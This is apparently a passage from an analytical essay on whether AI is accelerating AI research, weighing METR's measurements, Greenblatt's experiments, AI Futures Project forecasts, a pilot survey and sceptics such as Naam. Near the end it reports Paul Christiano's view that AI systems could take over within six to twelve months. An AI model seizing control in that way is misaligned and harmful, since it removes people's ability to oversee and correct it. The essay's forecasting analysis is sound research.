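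The same set-up did much worse on an AI research problem that people had already worked hard on. It made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. Greenblatt blames poor ideas, poor choices about which to pursue, and a lot of time spent waiting for experiments.

Greenblatt thinks an agent's performance depends heavily on whether it can check its own work. Developers can train a model on any task they can grade, but the agent can correct its mistakes along the way only if it can grade its work too. He thinks performance drops when the agent can't do this, and drops again, but by much less, when developers can't easily grade the work either.

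Newer models also make people faster at work that is easy to measure. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That figure compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI is probably larger. However, this was a small pilot on a single task, and running time is among the easiest things to measure in AI research.

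Small-scale training gives similarly quick feedback. In September 2026, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, mainly because of its results on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so it tests algorithmic progress on a small scale. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

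### When nobody can check it quickly

Passing a test isn't always enough, even in software. In March 2026, METR reported in one of its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular coding benchmark's tests.

Developers also find it harder to train models to choose what to work on. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is for a new research direction. Greenblatt thinks AI has quite bad judgement in many fields, and that its judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. One explanation he offers is that judgement comes mostly from pre-training, except in fields where a model has had a lot of reinforcement learning. He guesses pre-training improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall, though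 he thinks 2026 might be an unusually good year for it.

When Greenblatt tried to automate small AI safety projects, his agents could complete fairly straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their poor judgement was the biggest remaining obstacle.

Besides making bad choices, the agents sometimes judged poor work to be good. That is a serious weakness for an automated researcher, because trying many things helps only if it can tell which attempt was best.

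Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks assigned by its own employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. This gap between tests and everyday work may be widening. In early 2026, Greenblatt thought time horizons on tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. By November, Naam put the gap at more than thirtyfold. Faisal adds that in Naam's comparison, the real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time take people only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that Naam thinks the gap has roughly tripled since June. Greenblatt and Naam used different methods, which may explain some of the apparent change.

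### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI were already a large help to research in general, discoveries should be arriving faster. In August 2026, METR (2026) collected public records of discoveries and looked for changes in their rate around January 2026, when an effect of AI might have become visible. It counted discoveries whether or not anyone had credited AI. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

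According to the summary quoted by Human Progress, discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but optimisations, such as rewriting an algorithm to run faster, had not accelerated dramatically. The mathematics finding is out of date, since OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in October.

An earlier check of academic papers found even less sign of acceleration. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) reported in June that papers contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that the number of errors in mathematical theorems had not fallen. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

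Optimisation is the closest of METR's three fields to algorithmic progress in AI, so the lack of a clear acceleration there counts against a large speed-up by mid-2026. This evidence is limited because AI companies make many of the relevant discoveries and keep them secret. It does show that quick feedback isn't enough by itself to accelerate discovery, since a program's speed is quick to measure, yet faster algorithms didn't start appearing at anything like the rate of new security flaws. People may already have found the easy improvements to well-studied algorithms, while a lot of software has never had a careful security review.

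### Can cheap experiments make up for poor judgement?

These results could mean that weak judgement limits how much AI can speed up research. If a tenth of a researcher's time goes into decisions that AI can't help with, AI can never make that researcher more than ten times as fast. Greenblatt lists only a few parts of AI research that are cheap to check and don't require many ideas, such as writing efficient code for an already specified experiment, building internal tools, and testing prompts. Most research on training needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret them. By default, he expects a moderate speed-up before something else holds researchers back.

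The other reading is that an AI researcher can make up for bad choices by trying far more things. Greenblatt has heard that much recent progress came from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would still help a lot, especially if people supplied the ideas. In his own automated projects, he has compensated for poor judgement by having AI do the work more thoroughly than a person would bother to.

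Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher narrows eight ideas to one through three rounds of paired comparisons. If a person picks the better idea in 75% of comparisons, the best idea survives all three rounds 42% of the time. If an AI researcher picks the better idea in only 60%, the best idea survives 22% of the time, so the AI would need about twice as many experiments to try the best idea as often. The extra experiments hardly matter if most of their cost is labor, because AI labor is cheap, but if most of the cost is computing power, the company learns about half as much from the same chips.

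Wasting half the experiment compute reduces a speed-up but doesn't prevent it. In the constant-elasticity formula with a ρ of zero, thirty times as much labor makes progress 5.5 times as fast if experiments are chosen well and 3.9 times as fast if half the compute is wasted. With a ρ of −0.2, the figures are 4.1 and 2.6. The loss would be greater if AI had to choose among hundreds of ideas or failed to recognize good results.

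METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled favours the second reading for small speed-ups. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that chip supply had not started growing faster, so a strict limit from experiment compute would have prevented most of that gain. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. His argument assumes that METR's estimate is right and that AI was the main cause of the gain, and both are uncertain.

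For a speed-up of ten times or more, the first reading is more convincing. Small experiments can replace judgement only while researchers can learn what they need from them, and many changes that look good at small scale help less than expected in large models. Greenblatt thinks AI could use compute-heavy experiments better than the best researchers only if it matched their research taste, which at the recent rate of improvement was at least several years away.

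AI systems' weak judgement about which research projects to choose would also delay AGI itself, because AGI must, by definition, be about as good at this as skilled people. So this weakness mainly limits how fast algorithms improve in the years before AGI, and is a much weaker reason to expect slow progress once AGI arrives. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the speed-up doesn't compound.

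### From task length to algorithmic progress

Horizons grow because of better algorithms, but also because companies train with more compute, let models use more computation on each task, or build better tools around them. So a horizon can grow tenfold in a year without algorithms improving tenfold. Measuring algorithmic progress from this growth requires an estimate of how much horizons would lengthen from extra compute alone.

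The table combines METR's tenfold yearly growth with an assumed 4× yearly growth in training compute. The middle row uses the earlier rule of thumb that ten times the compute gives tasks five times as long.

| Ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by | Growth in effective compute per year | Algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10× | 2.5× |
| 5 | 27× | 7× |
| 3 | 125× | 31× |

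The same trend is consistent with ordinary or extremely fast algorithmic progress, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. The figures for algorithmic progress in all three rows also include any gains from better tools or longer running times.

Horizons don't convert directly into labor uplift either. In January 2026, METR (2026) explained that the conversion would require records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and coding by hand. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, guessed that AI would double the pace of research at AI companies once horizons reached about six months. METR's estimate for Anthropic was already close to a doubling in October, although the best public models could only manage tasks that take about a working week. Anthropic's internal models were better than the public ones, but probably not by enough to reach a six-month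 horizon.

The same post argues that the fast doubling is temporary. Horizons doubled every seven months until 2024 and about every three and a half months afterwards, when companies began moving compute into reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1% to 50% gives it fifty times as much compute with no increase in the total budget. A company can make this shift only once, and afterwards its reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than its total budget. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that doubling times will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at the old pace.

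The areas where the gains occurred give this some support. Epoch AI found that the measures that had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. A commenter on the post noticed that 80% horizons seemed to return to their old growth rate after OpenAI's o3. That is weak evidence, because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers and so doesn't estimate the 80% horizon independently of the 50% one.

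The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR still found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Companies may still have room to expand reinforcement learning, in which case growth in horizons should slow before long unless researchers find another method as productive. Alternatively, help from AI may have begun to replace reinforcement learning's contribution, and growth could continue at this pace or speed up further.

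## Forecasts and expert judgement

Forecasters usually publish the date they expect AGI to arrive, but much less often how fast they expect AI to be improving by then. The date is a poor guide to the pace. Someone may expect AGI in 2028 because they think AI is already close and ordinary progress will be enough, or because they think AI will soon make progress several times faster. The most detailed forecasts of the pace come from the AI Futures Project, the small group that wrote *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The group has since revised its forecasts several times.

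### From AI 2027 to a slower model

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, measures the pace of algorithmic progress with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI's help brings as much progress as five weeks without any AI newer than 2024. Neither case allows a large increase in computing power.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
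|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no delay |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – |

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make programming about 100 times as fast. Researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results, so they estimated an overall gain of only fivefold. The figure of 25 came mostly from surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

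Their simulation then divided the time people would need by a multiplier that rose from one milestone to the next. As the multiplier rose from 5 to 25, four years of human work took about four months.

AGI would probably arrive around the second milestone, so the forecast was that algorithms would then improve about 25 times as fast as people alone could improve them. This is hard to convert into a yearly rate, because the rate depends on how fast people alone would be making progress by then. If people alone kept improving algorithms 3.5× a year, even a multiplier of 5 would mean 3.5⁵, or about 525×, a year. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expected progress by people alone to slow as ideas got harder to find, so the rates they had in mind were lower.

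With median settings, the group's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from forecasting smaller speed-ups before that milestone.

Part of the change came from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, AI that doubled research output would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, however hard new ideas became to find. The old model also overestimated the speed-up from early AI. It assumed that halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in OOMs of effective compute, AI would already provide half of the eventual speed-up on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.2× if the final speed-up is 5×. A bug caused half of this overestimate, and an optimistic choice of curve caused the rest. The other three years of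 the change came from slower expected growth in compute and staff, from treating experiment compute as an input to research, and from changes to other settings.

The December model is also the closest the group has come to forecasting fast progress without a self-sustaining loop. In the median case, if better research judgement were the only thing driving progress, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings got shorter in only 38% of simulations. Even so, Lifland gave a 60% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence in under three years, and a 30% chance of under one year.

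Lifland's forecast of 60% was higher than the model's 43%, mainly because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. That automation could lead to superintelligence even if the software feedback loop were too weak to do so alone. Lifland's forecast therefore supports fast growth in capability more than fast algorithmic progress, since some of the growth would come from extra chips.

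### Three revisions in 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the expected date of a fully automated coder one to two years earlier. METR's time horizons had grown faster than the forecasters expected, and they now thought the horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The forecasters' views on how much AI speeds up research had changed little.

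Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but that the data wasn't available. By August the group had enough surveys and private estimates to try. In the simplest version, the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

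A 20-fold speed-up in coding would still speed up algorithmic progress by much less, for the same reasons that a 100-fold speed-up in coding became a 5-fold one in algorithmic progress in the original forecast. The August model also included the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms. This delay made very fast progress after automation less likely.

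METR's assessment of Anthropic came three months later. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from it, which they calculated was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance. With Greenblatt's early-2025 figures for compute and algorithms, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up implies algorithmic progress of about 22× a year, or roughly 2.5 times as many OOMs a year as before. That 2.5-fold increase is about half the multiplier that the original supplement gave for a superhuman coder.

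Lifland and colleagues now expect that an AI system able to fully replace human AI researchers will arrive in 2027. They reach this date in several ways, some of which assume no further acceleration. If AI's research judgement keeps improving at the recent rate, such a system arrives between July and September 2027. Extrapolating from the speed-ups reported by staff gives mid-2028. On either calculation, algorithms could be improving very fast by the time AGI arrives, even without a software-only singularity, but only if recent progress has been as fast as METR thinks.

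Another of their methods keeps the old model and discards every simulated history that doesn't match METR's estimate. The median date among the remaining histories is February 2027. It moves later if they also require AI's contribution to have been only 1.2-fold in May, because the histories that reach 1.7 by November usually grow faster than that. These results deserve little weight, because a model that gives such a low probability to what seems to have happened may have the wrong structure, and the few remaining simulations share that structure. The forecasters looked for the fault but could not reach strong conclusions.

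### A pilot survey

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey a slightly wider group about the pace itself: eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records in predicting general events. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

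| Median probability | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outdoes human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Extreme societal events, such as energy use halving or doubling in a year | Over 18% for each | Under 0.5% for each |

Effective compute includes growth in hardware, but both groups thought hardware was unlikely to speed up much. They thought post-training was the most likely source of a rapid acceleration. If we start from Greenblatt's figures and training compute still grows 4× a year, a threefold acceleration would require algorithms to improve almost 700× a year.

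The experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about the pace of progress than about its consequences. Seeing AI succeed at month-long projects would have removed most of their disagreement about acceleration, but even a tenfold acceleration would not have ended their disagreement about extreme events. The experts mostly interpreted a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that interpretation. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more doubtful.

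The superforecasters' 8% now looks too low. The question's baseline ends in early 2024, before reasoning models. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, the leading models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. METR's fit to models from all developers put the latest pace at 1.4 times that of March 2024 to October 2025. Multiplying these ratios gives an acceleration of about 2.8. Both ratios are uncertain and the pace would have to last for two years, but it could still rise in the two years that remain.

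METR considers the survey only suggestive. Participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. The experts were also not typical AI researchers. METR had invited them partly for their forecasting experience, and only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science.

### The doubters

The futurist Ramez Naam argued at length against an intelligence explosion in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology".

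*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's case as four arguments: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research; each gain in AI's ability produces a smaller speed-up than the last; faster progress takes exponentially more computing power and money; and AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. Naam adds that companies may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would help as much as many people expect.

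Less than six weeks after the argument about acceleration was made, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. This is evidence against the argument, but it could still be right if the doubling came from a late start on reasoning training. The argument about short tasks is better supported, since OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of their two- to four-hour research tasks in November.

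Naam's point about cost also gained support. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each further unit of progress cost more. This is a good reason to doubt that the acceleration can continue by itself, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress before AGI, because companies have so far been willing to pay.

Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is harder to reconcile with METR's findings. Cunningham, Whitfill and their colleagues measure that strength on a scale where the loop sustains itself at 1. If Naam means the same quantity, its present strength would be 0.1 to 0.2. Feedback that weak would eventually raise algorithmic progress from 3× a year to only 3.4–3.9×. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of a doubling implies a much larger effect, so at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

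Davidson argues that sceptics of an intelligence explosion can't dismiss the speed-up by denying that AI caused it. If progress became faster without much extra labor from AI, each unit of research must have produced more progress than before, which strengthens a different link in the feedback loop, the one from research to progress. This argument holds if research has become permanently more productive, but not if reinforcement learning provided a burst of easy gains that will soon run out. Davidson updated strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

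*Lossy self-improvement* takes a similar position to Naam's. It predicts that AI will become central to building AI, but that each addition of compute and agents will bring more waste and repetition, so progress will look more linear than exponential. Progress can still be linear on a capability index while algorithms improve very fast.

Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with the doubters and expects algorithmic progress to become "radically faster" once AI matches the best human researchers. In the passage Smith quotes, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became superhuman, because in both fields researchers can check the answers and make progress by persistently combining known ideas. The comparison holds better for ideas that can be tested in small training runs than for ideas that help only large models.

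Anson Ho of Epoch AI is more cautious than Patel, but he still expects automation to speed up progress. His 15% figure is for a very demanding threshold of about five OOMs of software progress in one year. That equals five years of progress at his estimate of the current rate, or more than ten years at 3× a year. In the worked example with a weak loop and 30 times as much research input, software gained about 3.3 OOMs in the first year, which is extremely fast but well below Ho's threshold.

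The later evidence doesn't contradict Ho. METR's main estimate for Anthropic implies about 1.6 OOMs of algorithmic progress a year, and the top of its range implies 2.7. Both would have to rise a lot to reach five OOMs a year, though neither describes a company that has fully automated its research. Ho is a well-known doubter of the intelligence explosion, but his 15% for the most extreme outcome falls inside the 10–40% that Davidson, a well-known proponent, gives to a similar event.

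### How earlier forecasts turned out

Past forecasts have contained large errors in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable quantities in their scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. The figure depends on the averaging method. In February, counting every prediction equally instead of grouping them by subject already gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

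AI's contribution to research speed lagged much further behind. At one point the group graded it at only 17% of the predicted level, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. By November they thought this contribution was five months ahead of schedule. Actual research speed may have changed a lot during 2026, but a swing that large also shows that nobody had been measuring it well.

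Other forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress. Davidson's earlier model of AI progress predicted AGI in 2040, but according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both compute and algorithms then advanced faster than he had assumed. With newer data, the same model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought that growth in benchmark results, especially time horizons, would probably slow within a year or two because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. Eleven months later, METR found no slowdown, though his two years are not yet up. Greenblatt also underestimated time horizons on easily checked software tasks.

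Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. But recent forecasts have erred in both directions, so it would be a mistake to assume that the next one is also too slow. *AI 2027* was too fast on most measures, the December 2025 model overcorrected, and the August 2026 model missed the speed-up that METR reported three months later. The forecasters were better at projecting benchmarks and spending than at judging how much AI helps researchers, which matters most for the pace of progress near AGI.

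### A small circle and a redacted report

Many of these forecasters use each other's work. Greenblatt helped Cotra with the modelling behind her tenfold estimate of labor uplift, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt in his August estimate of how quickly coding speed-ups were growing. The November forecast includes a toy model by Davidson. Forecasters are also involved in scoring forecasts, since the AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis of a survey meant partly to track the outlook behind *AI 2027*.

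Sharing work in this way helps people find mistakes, and forecasters in the circle do disagree. But five forecasts from it provide much less evidence than five independent ones. Individual forecasters can also hold their views loosely. In the comments under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster compared their own dates with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected the comparison after more thought and said their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

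In November 2026, METR's assessment changed the views of much of the circle. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their new forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who changed their views in response, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Forecasters outside METR and Anthropic could not check most of the key evidence because of Anthropic's redactions.

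*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that the assessment appeared about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, at which the company hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Talk of an intelligence explosion is part of what attracts investors to AI. But METR also concluded that Anthropic's own public report had understated the acceleration, which one would not expect if the company were exaggerating its progress.

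An honest error is the more likely danger because it would affect all these forecasts together. If the overall speed-up was only 1.3×, the low end of METR's range, Greenblatt's baseline would imply algorithmic progress of about 8× a year instead of 38×, and the forecasts of November 2026 would have moved much too far.
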